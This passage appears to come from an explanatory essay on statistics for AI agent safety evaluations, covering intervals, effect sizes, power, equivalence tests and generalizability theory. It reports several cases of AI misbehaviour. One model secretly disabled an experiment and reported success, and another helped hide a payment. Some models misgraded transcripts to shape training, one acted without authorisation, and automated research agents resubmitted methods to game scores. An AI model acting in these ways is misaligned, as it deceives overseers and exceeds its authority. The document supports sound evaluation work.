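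Publishing the parts of the distance solves much of this problem. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao examine the gap in means and the gap in standard deviations as well as the distance, and so found that their models were mostly too uniform. For a small safety test, the developer may not need a special measure. It could list the number of safe runs out of five for each of Agent A's six scenarios, such as 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 2 or 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4. Either list is shorter than the definition of a Wasserstein distance, and any reader can see where the agent failed.

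## The case for small studies and composites as working tools

A developer who sees that agent A deleted the backups in three of five runs will probably read the records of those runs before calculating anything. This is a sensible use of a small study, and it doesn't require an interval or a distance measure.

How much evidence a study needs depends on what it claims. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen. Showing that one method beats another requires a fair comparison, but the scores can be fairly meaningless in absolute terms as long as better methods score higher. Showing that an agent is safe requires far more evidence than a few dozen runs can provide.

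### One failure proves that it can happen

A single genuine deletion of backups proves that an agent's failure rate in that scenario is above zero, and the developer doesn't need to know the rate to take away the agent's permission to delete files. Small studies are also good at finding common failures. If an agent fails in a share p of independent runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 20 runs, this is 88% if p is 10%, but only 18% if p is 1%.

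Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used small studies in this way in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They wrote simulated deployments in which an agent's failure would plausibly do harm, and ran them with Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model plays the people around the model under test. Then they read the transcripts, revised the scenarios, and wrote up the clearest failures as case studies.

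In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent at an AI lab, secretly disabled an experiment it had objected to and reported a routine success. In another, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a suspicious payment from investors. Several Claude models grading other models' transcripts gave wrong grades when the prompt implied that correct grades would train future models to stop refusing. Claude Opus 4.5 tried and failed to report a safety concern outside the company, then steered a hesitant employee towards doing it.

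Lynch and colleagues describe these cases as early warning signs, not real incidents. They aim to give developers concrete failures to measure and guard against, and don't claim such failures are common in real use.

### Why the case studies give no general rate

The researchers did count how often some of the failures recurred. They ran the sabotage scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and had an LLM judge classify the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while the other ten models never did. The Wilson interval for 11 out of 20 is 34% to 74%, so the behaviour clearly recurs in Gemini under these conditions.

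The interval doesn't apply to other scenarios, because the researchers were searching for scenarios that produce failures. A developer might try 100 scenarios, find that an agent fails 55% of the time in one and never in the rest, and publish only the one with failures. The 55% is correct for that scenario, but the average over all 100 is 0.55%. Readers can't calculate that average without knowing about the 99 omitted scenarios.

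Selection also distorts comparisons between models. Lynch and colleagues developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model might only mean that nobody looked for a version that would lead it to commit sabotage. Readers cannot correct for this by assuming that the models used to develop a scenario score worst on it. Much of the work on the fraud scenario was against Opus 4.5, yet that model tampered with company records in only 2 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 for DeepSeek V4.

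Changes to a scenario can matter as much as the choice of model. The whistleblowing case study came from Opus 4.5, but the model itself never sent confidential information outside the company in 20 runs of the final version. It sometimes did in earlier versions, in which the employee played a more active part.

The proof also applies only to the simulation. Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the sabotage scenario might be a test. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, too few runs to show whether the suspicion made a difference. For the main case study, the researchers chose a transcript in which Gemini doesn't mention a test, though they acknowledge that a model can recognise one without saying so.

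### What a few transcripts can teach

Averages don't explain why an agent failed. GPT-5.5 tampered with records in 13 of 20 runs of the fraud scenario. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, it helped the founder without mentioning that this might be fraud. In another run, it noticed the problem and refused, and in a third, it noticed and warned the investors from the founder's laptop without authorisation. A model that misses the harm needs a different fix from one that sees it and acts without permission, and the rate of record tampering doesn't distinguish between them.

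Reading outputs can also correct an average. In the grading experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 at first gave the wrong grade in 50% of calls. Many of its other answers contained no usable grade, mostly because it had reached its text limit while still deliberating. With a higher limit, the rate of wrong grades rose to 74%. More calls under the old limit would have made the 50% estimate more precise without correcting it.

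Reading transcripts closely is more attractive for agents than for chatbots because agents cost more to test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) points out that some failures may appear only in work that lasts for days. Observing them reliably could take many long runs, and a team that can pay for only five should probably read all five closely. Readers may, however, remember the most vivid transcript and treat it as typical. Lynch and colleagues reduce this risk by publishing all the transcripts from their experiments, including those in which nothing went wrong.

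### Fair comparisons from unrepresentative material

A comparison can be valid even if the test material is unrepresentative, provided both conditions use the same material. For the grading experiment, Lynch and colleagues deliberately picked 18 transcripts in which a Claude model refuses an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct grade was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that transcripts with this grade would be used to discourage such behaviour in future models, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong grade in 74% of 90 calls. When the prompt said the same about transcripts with the opposite grade, the error rate was 3%.

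These transcripts can't show how often Opus 4.8 misgrades transcripts in general. But they were identical in both conditions, so the changed sentence is the only plausible explanation for such a large gap. The gap was 71 points, and its standard error would be about 11 points even if repeated calls on the same transcript added no information, leaving 18 observations per condition. Most comparisons between agents or training methods are less clear-cut than this one.

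### A composite that agents can improve

With a single number to compare methods, researchers can also automate the search for better ones. Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per method, and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks.

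The score for one benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

The baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is 1. A rise from 0.40 to 0.70 closes half the gap, as does a rise from 0.90 to 0.95, so small errors matter more when the baseline is high. Chen and colleagues therefore excluded benchmarks with baselines of 0.9 or more. They combined the fractions of the gap closed with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on even a single benchmark scored zero overall.

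The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For deception, the best method closed 82% in the main run. Twenty-eight safety researchers also submitted ideas for seven kinds of misbehaviour, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had up to eight hours per idea and never saw a score, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

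The researchers also warn that the best of 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. If 150 methods each had a true pass rate of 50% on a 200-item benchmark, with independent errors, the highest score would be about 59%. Some agents tried to exploit this noise. The researchers found 39 cheating attempts among 1,601 methods, and 26 of those attempts involved resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score.

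### Testing the gains elsewhere

A higher score means little if the agent has only learned the test, so Chen and colleagues checked each result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The gains also held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri audits, which were not used to select the methods, the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

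Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When the researchers gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model processes), its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 12%. This is a good argument for composites, even if their parts don't measure a single trait, because it is harder to game several different tests at once than to game one.

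The composite was less useful for choosing among the best methods. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions in the ranking for two kinds of misbehaviour. They ran 100 audits of each method, and lower scores are better.

| Method's position in the ranking | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
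| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Choosing a middle-ranked method over the lowest-ranked one brought most of the benefit, and going from there to the top-ranked method added little or nothing. The lowest-ranked deception method had a slightly positive composite score but made the model more deceptive in the audit. Four methods for each kind of misbehaviour are too few to establish a general pattern, and the researchers leave the explanation open. In the meantime, a developer could reasonably use the composite score to discard weak methods, then choose among the strong ones by other means.

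The methods also made the models worse at following instructions, but the test for side effects was too weak to catch this. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the trained model's 95% interval on any of three ability tests lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 items per test, a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was large enough for rejection, but drops in all ten runs would be unlikely if the training had no effect. The researchers therefore say that the check can rule out a collapse in ability but not a smaller loss.

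The study's first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which fits the evidence better.

### From small models to production

An earlier experiment shows how a very high score can fail to carry over. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. This score rates a training method, not an agent's behavior.

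Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter summary, reports that the best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Another leading method recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened results in coding.

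The researchers then tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say the idea they tested was a different one, which had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. The trial therefore doesn't show that the 97% method would fail in production, though it does show that success with small models is weak evidence of success with large ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that they hadn't found a good way to extract the signal the method needs from the larger model.

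The August study came closer to success with a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the score on Petri audits, so the audits were no longer an independent test. Chen and colleagues also caution that the result covers only ten kinds of misbehaviour and doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole.

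### Should alignment research have a score?

*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, an online essay, argues that researchers make faster progress when they agree on how to measure it. People who design model architectures, for example, try to reduce a model's errors in predicting text. Alignment researchers have no equivalent measure, so they struggle to train newcomers, see which approaches are working, and settle disagreements without deferring to a few prominent people.

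The essay proposes a measure for auditing, the branch of the field in which investigators look for hidden flaws in a model. Researchers would plant known flaws in test models, let an auditing agent search for them, and count how often it succeeds. They could then give the agent a new tool and see whether its success rate rises. The test can be repeated fairly because researchers can restart the agent with no memory of the answer, which they can't do with a human auditor.

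The essay acknowledges that only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits existed when it was written, so researchers had to use it both to develop the agents and to evaluate them. It also acknowledges that planted flaws may differ from those that arise naturally. In the discussion below the essay, one participant estimated that the existing test model had taken 8 to 12 person-months to build.

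One critic there objects to the whole approach, arguing that major scientific advances often change which questions matter, so a score chosen beforehand can steer people away from such advances. The critic also thinks junior researchers should learn to understand misalignment instead of optimising someone else's proxy. The author agrees that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" but replies that critics should explain what is wrong with this one. That reply seems fair, since the essay doesn't propose scoring everything, but the critic's worry is still a good reason not to let one score decide which research gets done.

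Another commenter expects most auditing tools either to solve a given test model or to fail on it completely. If so, raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% matters much less than finding a tool that obviously helps. Small studies would then be well suited to the early stages of research, because an effect that large shows up in a few runs.

The case for automation has grown since then. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that researchers should give AI systems tasks with easily checked scores, while people decide which scores are worth improving. Some questions don't fit this division of labour, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research can be dangerous where people can't reliably judge the results, because errors may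 go unnoticed.

### Showing that an agent is safe

A score that is useful for research is a poor basis for calling an agent safe. Another critic of the essay points out that an auditor might find every planted flaw and still miss a new kind of flaw, especially in a system that hides its flaws from the test. Chen and colleagues face a similar limit, because their agents can't improve a score for a failure that nobody can measure yet.

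Thirty runs are also too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%. If agent A had passed all 30, and the runs were independent, a true failure rate of 9.5% would still have produced that result one time in 20. To lower that 9.5% limit to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Those runs would have to use scenarios that represent the agent's real work and that the developer hadn't used to improve the agent. A thorough search that finds no failures is still encouraging, but readers can judge how encouraging only if the developer reports how many scenarios it tried and how hard it pushed the agent to fail.

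## What differences a few dozen experiments can show

Agent A's developer claimed that A was better aligned than B, in the sense of behaving as intended. The evidence on safe conduct is that A had 27 safe runs out of 30 and B had 24. Both scores contain random error, so the gap between them can be less certain than either score.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume each agent's 30 runs are independent, with one run in each of 30 scenarios. The original design, with five runs in each of six scenarios, would usually give wider intervals for the difference.

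### The size of the difference

An effect size describes how large a difference is. The simplest is the raw difference, here 0.90 − 0.80, or 10 percentage points. If the two sets of runs are unrelated, the standard error of the difference combines the standard errors of the two scores, √(0.055² + 0.073²) = 0.091. The 95% interval is about −8 to 28 points, which includes a small lead for B.

Raw differences are easy to understand when the units mean something, as with safe runs. A gap of 0.4 on a judge's ten-point scale is harder to interpret. Cohen's d therefore divides the difference by the typical spread of individual results:

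d = (mean of A − mean of B) / s, where s = √((s_A² + s_B²) / 2).

This version of s applies when both agents have the same number of runs. The standard deviations are 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B, so s is 0.35 and d is 0.28. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels can mislead in a safety test, because A's lead counts as small even though B failed twice as often.

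In small samples, d tends to be slightly too far from zero. Hedges' correction multiplies it by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of runs. This shrinks d by about 1% with 60 runs, but would shrink it by about 10% with only 10 runs (five per agent).

Cohen's h is an effect size designed for proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p_A − 2 arcsin √p_B.

Proportions vary less from sample to sample when they are close to 0 or 1, so a 10-point gap is easier to detect there than in the middle of the scale. The arcsine transformation in h accounts for this by stretching the ends of the scale. The gap between 50% and 60% has an h of 0.20, compared with 0.28 for the gap between 80% and 90% and 0.64 for the gap between 90% and 100%.

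An effect size is an estimate and should be reported with an interval. The standard error of h is about √(1/30 + 1/30) = 0.26, so the interval for A and B runs from −0.22 to 0.79. The data are compatible with anything from a small lead for B to a large lead for A, so it would be a mistake to call the difference "small" based on the estimate of 0.28.

### Comparing the agents scenario by scenario

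The calculation so far ignores the fact that both agents faced the same 30 scenarios. Suppose their results line up as follows:

| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe | 23 | 4 |
| A unsafe | 1 | 2 |

A paired comparison uses the difference between the agents in each scenario, which is 1 if only A was safe, −1 if only B was safe, and 0 otherwise. The average is still (4 − 1)/30, or 10 points. The variance of the 30 differences is 5/30 − 0.10² = 0.157, so the standard error is √(0.157/30) = 0.072 and the interval is about −4 to 24 points. This interval is narrower than the previous one because the agents tend to fail in the same scenarios. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in error and recommends it whenever two models answer the same questions. The Bonett–Price interval, which Arawjo prefers for samples this small, adds one imaginary scenario where only A was safe and one where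 only B was, giving about −6.5 to 25 points.

McNemar's test asks whether the disagreements favour one agent by more than chance would explain. It uses only the five scenarios in which the agents differed. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, the cases in which both succeed or both fail carry no information about which is better. If neither agent had an advantage, each disagreement would be a fair coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1, in either direction, is

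2 × (5 + 1) / 2⁵ = 0.375.

This is the p-value, and researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Arawjo recommends a less cautious version of the test, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives a p-value of 0.22, still far from significant.

Five disagreements could never have been enough for the exact test. If A had won all five, the p-value would have been 2/32, or 0.0625. Six is the smallest number that can produce a significant result, and only if all six go in the same direction, which gives 2/64, or 0.031. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, shows how to spot this problem in advance. Sethi tested methods that let an agent double-check its answers to mathematics problems and replace the doubtful ones. On one set of problems, only four of the agent's original answers were wrong,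 so even a perfect method could have improved at most four results, fewer than the six required.

The same limit applies to attempts to improve agent A, which has only three unsafe runs. If a new version behaved safely in all 30 scenarios, the two versions would differ in only three, all in the new version's favor, and the p-value would be 0.25. A small test can therefore show less about further improvements when an agent already performs well.

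Splits like A's and B's occur in real tests of agents. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models carry out authorised requests and refuse otherwise identical unauthorised ones. Each comparison covered 45 pairs of requests, and a model passed a pair only if it handled both requests correctly. On one type of attack, MiniMax M2.7 gained four passes and lost one when it was given a list of permitted actions, so the p-value was again 0.375. On another type, it gained 22 passes and lost none, which is clearly significant, so a few dozen scenarios are enough to detect an effect that large.

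Their results also show why the choice of method matters when there are few disagreements. With the list of permitted actions, GLM 5.1 completed five more authorised requests on one type of attack, and it still completed every one it had completed without the list. The bootstrap interval for this improvement was 2 to 20 points, which excludes zero, but the exact p-value was 0.062. A reader who saw only the interval would probably have considered the improvement established.

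A headline gap can also look much less convincing in a paired analysis. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), 21.4% of a Gemini agent's reports passed the reviewers' criteria, compared with 9.5% for each of two rivals. But on the 70 prompts for which all three agents had grades, the cases where only one of two agents passed were evenly split for every pair, and none of the differences was significant.

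Ignoring the pairing can cause the opposite problem. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used McNemar's test to detect 52 hidden biases in language models and reported an interval for each effect size, which few studies do. But 17 of the 52 intervals included zero, possibly because the study used the Agresti–Caffo method, which treats the two sets of results as independent.

### How many experiments a comparison needs

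Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. An observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and in 80% of studies it will be no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true difference. To have 80% power, a study therefore needs enough runs that the true difference is at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

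Suppose that A's true rate of safe conduct is 90% and B's is 80%. With n independent runs per agent, the squared standard error of the difference is (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20)/n, or 0.25/n. Setting the difference of 0.10 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × 0.25 / 0.10² = 196.

The developer would need about 200 independent runs per agent and has 30. If it ran each scenario five times and those runs had the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, it would need about 600 runs per agent.

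With 30 runs per agent, the smallest standardised difference, such as d or h, that a study can detect with 80% power is about 0.72. This is 2.80 times the standard error, which is about √(2/30). If B's true rate were 80%, A's would have to be about 99% to differ by this much. The study can still detect smaller differences, but it will miss them more than 20% of the time.

Pairing reduces the number of scenarios needed. The formula is the same, but it uses the variance of the per-scenario differences between the agents. If the true variance were the 0.157 observed for A and B, the developer would need 2.80² × 0.157/0.10², or about 123 scenarios, each run once by each agent. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two calculations for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. For the median pair, the unpaired formula required 2.15 times as many questions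 as the paired one.

Kotawala also warns against a common shortcut, multiplying 2.80²/h² by 1 minus the correlation between the agents. For A and B this gives about 60 scenarios, half the correct number, because it includes the variation in only one agent's results. A test of that size would have far less power than intended.

Halving the difference between two agents quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. Miller calculates that detecting a gap of 3 points would take about 969 questions under fairly typical assumptions, and suggests that new tests include at least 1,000. Even 1,000 questions may not be enough to rank the best models. MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, has 12,032 questions, but Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten were too small for a test of that size to detect with 80% power.

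### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

A small study that finds a significant difference will usually overstate it. Suppose again that A's true lead is 10 points, and that many developers each compare the agents using 30 independent runs per agent. The standard error is about 9 points, so a lead must be about 18 points to be significant. Only about one in five developers will observe a lead that large, and they will all report at least 18 points or so when the true lead is 10.

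| Runs per agent | Chance of a significant result | Average lead among significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19% | 23 points |
| 50 | 29% | 18 points |
| 100 | 52% | 14 points |
| 200 | 81% | 11 points |
| 400 | 98% | 10 points |

The figures in the table assume true rates of 90% and 80% and use the normal approximation without pairing. The average significant result is more than twice the true lead with 30 runs, but only about a tenth too large with 200.

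The problem is worse when the true difference is small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), which is about medical research, cites a simulation of a study with 6% power by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin. The simulated study's significant results exaggerated the true effect almost tenfold on average, and 24% of them had the wrong sign. If A's true lead were 2 or 3 points, the developer's test would have about this much power, so a significant result would be nearly useless as an estimate of the lead and could quite easily favour the wrong agent.

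An exaggerated result can also make the next study too small. A developer who believed the 23-point lead and assumed the same spread of results would plan a follow-up with fewer than 40 runs per agent. Detecting the true lead of 10 points takes about 200 runs per agent, so the follow-up would probably fail to find a significant difference. Readers might then conclude that A had become worse or that somebody had made a mistake, when in fact the original estimate was too high.

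The exaggeration comes from selection, so it can occur without a significance test. Developers also tend to overstate their agent's lead if they publish a comparison only when it wins by a wide margin, or if they test many measures and report the most favourable. A's observed lead of 10 points isn't significant, but readers still need to know whether the developer would have published the comparison if B had won.

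### When neither agent seems safer

The p-value of 0.375 also doesn't show that the two agents are equally safe, though B's developer might claim it does. The paired interval includes zero, but it also includes a 24-point lead for A. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that no difference is detectable if the evaluation is small enough. If a non-significant result proved equality, developers could prove that any two agents were equally safe by testing them very little.

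A developer can use an equivalence test to support a claim of equal safety. Before seeing the results, the developer chooses a margin, the largest difference too small to matter. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that A is better by at least the margin and one to rule out that A is worse by at least that much. If each test allows a 5% error rate, this is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

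If the margin is 5 points, the agents also fail the equivalence test, because the 90% paired interval for the difference between A and B runs from about −2 to 22 points. The data therefore show neither that the agents differ nor that they are equally safe.

Researchers can report the tightest margin their data would support instead of choosing one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own processing, does this. For A and B, this margin is about 22 points. Even if both agents had passed 27 of 30 independent runs each, with no observed difference, the data could have shown only that they were within about 13 points of each other.

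Showing that two agents are about equally safe often takes more data than showing that they differ. If both agents' true rate of safe runs were 90%, it would take about 620 independent runs of each to have an 80% chance of confirming that their rates are within 5 points of each other. Confirming that they are within 2 points would take about 3,900 runs of each.

Larger safety studies can meet such a standard. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether a model's scaffold changes its scores on safety benchmarks, with a margin of 2 points, which the researchers considered the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. Four of the 12 comparisons met the standard. In one scaffold, called ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. ReAct changed the score on BBQ, the bias test, by −0.2 points, with a 90% interval of −0.7 to 0.3. A scaffold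 with several agents lowered the BBQ score by 7.6 points, well outside the margin.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still too small to matter. Across all the benchmarks combined, the effect of ReAct was significant but within the 2-point margin. *NOLLI* (2026) reports that four models' scores on puzzles differed significantly between English and Korean, but by no more than 4.8 points, which was within its 10-point margin.

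A 10-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but it would be a poor choice for deleting backups. With enough data, an agent that deleted backups in 11% of runs would count as equivalent to one that deleted them in 2%. The margin is a judgement about how much extra harm is acceptable, so the developer should fix it in advance and justify it.

### Right conclusions and wrong effect sizes

Significance and effect size can also diverge when the aim is for agents to resemble people. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) recreated 12 well-known experiments on human behaviour with language models as participants. The experiments cover economic games, social psychology and biases in judgement, and their human samples ranged from a few dozen people to over 2,100. Liu and colleagues analysed the models' answers with each study's original statistical tests, then calculated one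 score for whether the answers supported the human study's conclusion and another for whether the effects matched the human ones in size.

The Probability Alignment Score (PAS) measures agreement about whether an effect exists. It starts from the Bayes factor Λ, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. The formula π = Λ/(1 + Λ) converts this into the probability that the effect exists, assuming even odds beforehand. With π_h for the human data and π_a for the agent's, the score for one test is

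PAS = π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a).

The score is the probability that the effect exists in both the human and the simulated participants, or in neither. In a study of the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices, the human evidence was so strong that π_h was nearly 1. If the simulated participants produced a Bayes factor of 0.15, π_a would be 0.13, and the score would be about the same. Liu and colleagues used a version that also separates the two directions of an effect, so a strong simulated effect in the opposite direction to the human one scores close to zero.

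The score also reduces the influence of underpowered human studies. If the human evidence is ambiguous, π_h is 0.5 and the basic formula gives 0.5 whatever the agent does, so failing to reproduce what may be noise doesn't affect the agent's score. By contrast, simply counting how often the agent and human results agree on significance would treat human p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 as opposites. Liu and colleagues mostly avoided ambiguous cases by choosing effects that other researchers had replicated. They also gave each simulation the same number of participants as the original study, because a developer could otherwise change whether a result was significant by changing the sample size.

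The Effect Consistency Score (ECS) compares effect sizes, converted to Cohen's d, across several tests:

ECS = ρ × 2σ_a σ_h / (σ_a² + σ_h² + (μ_a − μ_h)²).

Here ρ is the correlation between the agent's effect sizes and the human ones, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the effect sizes. The correlation is high if the effects that are large in people are also large in the agent. The second factor is 1 if the two sets of effects have the same average and spread, and lower otherwise.

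An agent can do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose three human effects have a d of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with strong evidence for each, and an agent produces effects of 4, 6 and 8. The agent supports every human conclusion, so its PAS is close to 1. Its effects also correlate perfectly with the human ones, but they are ten times too large, so its ECS is only 0.02. Another agent might reproduce the three effect sizes exactly, for an ECS of 1, but with so few simulated participants that the evidence is ambiguous and its PAS is about 0.5.

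The real results include milder versions of both cases. Liu and colleagues tested ten models under four conditions: no instructions, a request to act as a human participant, a demographic profile, and a profile with a life story.

| Agent | PAS | ECS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with a demographic profile | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| GPT 5 Nano with no added instructions | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 acting as a participant | 0.36 | 0.27 |

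Gemini had the highest PAS of all the agents, so a researcher who wants to know whether an effect exists would choose it. Claude Haiku had the highest ECS, so a researcher might prefer it for finding out which of several effects is largest. But neither is good enough to replace human participants. Random error in the human data limits even a perfect imitator to an ECS of about 0.93, and Claude Haiku reached less than a third of that.

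The agents mainly failed to match the pattern of human effects, rather than their overall scale. For Claude Haiku, the factor for average and spread was 0.90, but the correlation with human effect sizes was 0.29, and no agent's correlation was above 0.31. On individual tests, agents tended either to reproduce the human effect closely or to miss it almost completely.

Liu and colleagues also ran an ordinary significance test of whether the agents' effects differed from the human ones. Every agent's effects differed significantly (p < 0.001), so the test couldn't help users choose between agents. With enough data, such a test can detect even small departures from human behaviour, but users also need to know how large those departures are.

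Some of the benchmark's comparisons rest on very little data. Adding demographic profiles raised the PAS of nine of the ten models, by 0.03 on average, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.049). Adding life stories to the profiles made no significant difference (p = 0.82). The published scores give a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.03 for the average effect of the life stories, so the stories could still help or hurt almost as much as the profiles appear to help. The standard errors that Liu and colleagues report for each agent, at most 0.015, also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of the 12 studies.

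## Whether more experiments would settle the matter

When a comparison between agents A and B is inconclusive, more runs of the same test can help show whether A leads under that test's conditions. About 200 independent runs per agent would probably detect a true 10-point lead. But the test covers only one scaffold, one kind of scenario and one way of asking. If A's lead depends on any of these, more runs will measure it more precisely without revealing that it disappears under other conditions.

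### Dividing the variation

Generalizability theory is a method for estimating how much a ranking would change under different conditions. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on psychological measurement, and Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied it to AI agents in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*.

The analyst first chooses what to rank. A customer who will use agent A as sold wants to rank complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, but a company that plans to build its own scaffold wants to rank the underlying models.

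The analyst then names the conditions under which the ranking should hold, such as new tasks or new scaffolds. This determines what counts as noise. If a model does well only with one scaffold, the customer can rely on that advantage because the scaffold comes with the product, but the company can't because it will use a different one.

The next step is to split the variance of the scores. Suppose several models attempt the same tasks through the same scaffolds. Part of the variance reflects lasting differences between the models, and part comes from interactions, as when one model does unusually well on certain tasks or with a certain scaffold. The rest is chance, together with effects of particular combinations of model, task and scaffold that can't be separated from chance. Task difficulty doesn't affect the ranking, since a hard task lowers every model's score.

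Finally, the analyst divides the signal by the signal plus the noise. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, this gives

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_R/(t × s)).

V_M is the variance between models, V_MT is the variance from the interaction of models with tasks, V_MS is the variance from the interaction of models with scaffolds, and V_R is the remaining variance. The test uses t tasks and s scaffolds. The result, the generalizability coefficient, runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all signal).

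As the number of tasks grows, V_MT/t and V_R/(t × s) shrink towards zero, but V_MS/s stays the same. With unlimited tasks, the reliability is therefore

V_M / (V_M + V_MS/s).

If V_MS is as large as V_M and the tester uses one scaffold, reliability cannot exceed 0.5. A second scaffold raises the limit to 0.67.

The formula for complete systems has no such limit. Differences between scaffolds (V_S) and the interaction V_MS now count as signal, and the number of tasks divides all the noise, including the interaction of scaffolds with tasks (V_ST):

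(V_M + V_S + V_MS) / (V_M + V_S + V_MS + (V_MT + V_ST + V_R)/t).

As the number of tasks grows, the probability that the better of two finished products scores higher approaches 1. A larger sample can therefore settle which product does better on tasks of a given kind, even if it can't settle which underlying model is better.

### What more tasks would add

Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. Nearly all of the runs came from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project, and covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds. On these nine, the reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for underlying models. Five of the nine show the range:

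| Benchmark | Tasks | Complete systems | Underlying models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

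Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097, the gain on τ-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web has nearly seven times as many tasks as CORE-Bench Hard but is far worse at ranking models. Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks already measure each pairing of model and scaffold well, so more tasks would mostly repeat the same results.

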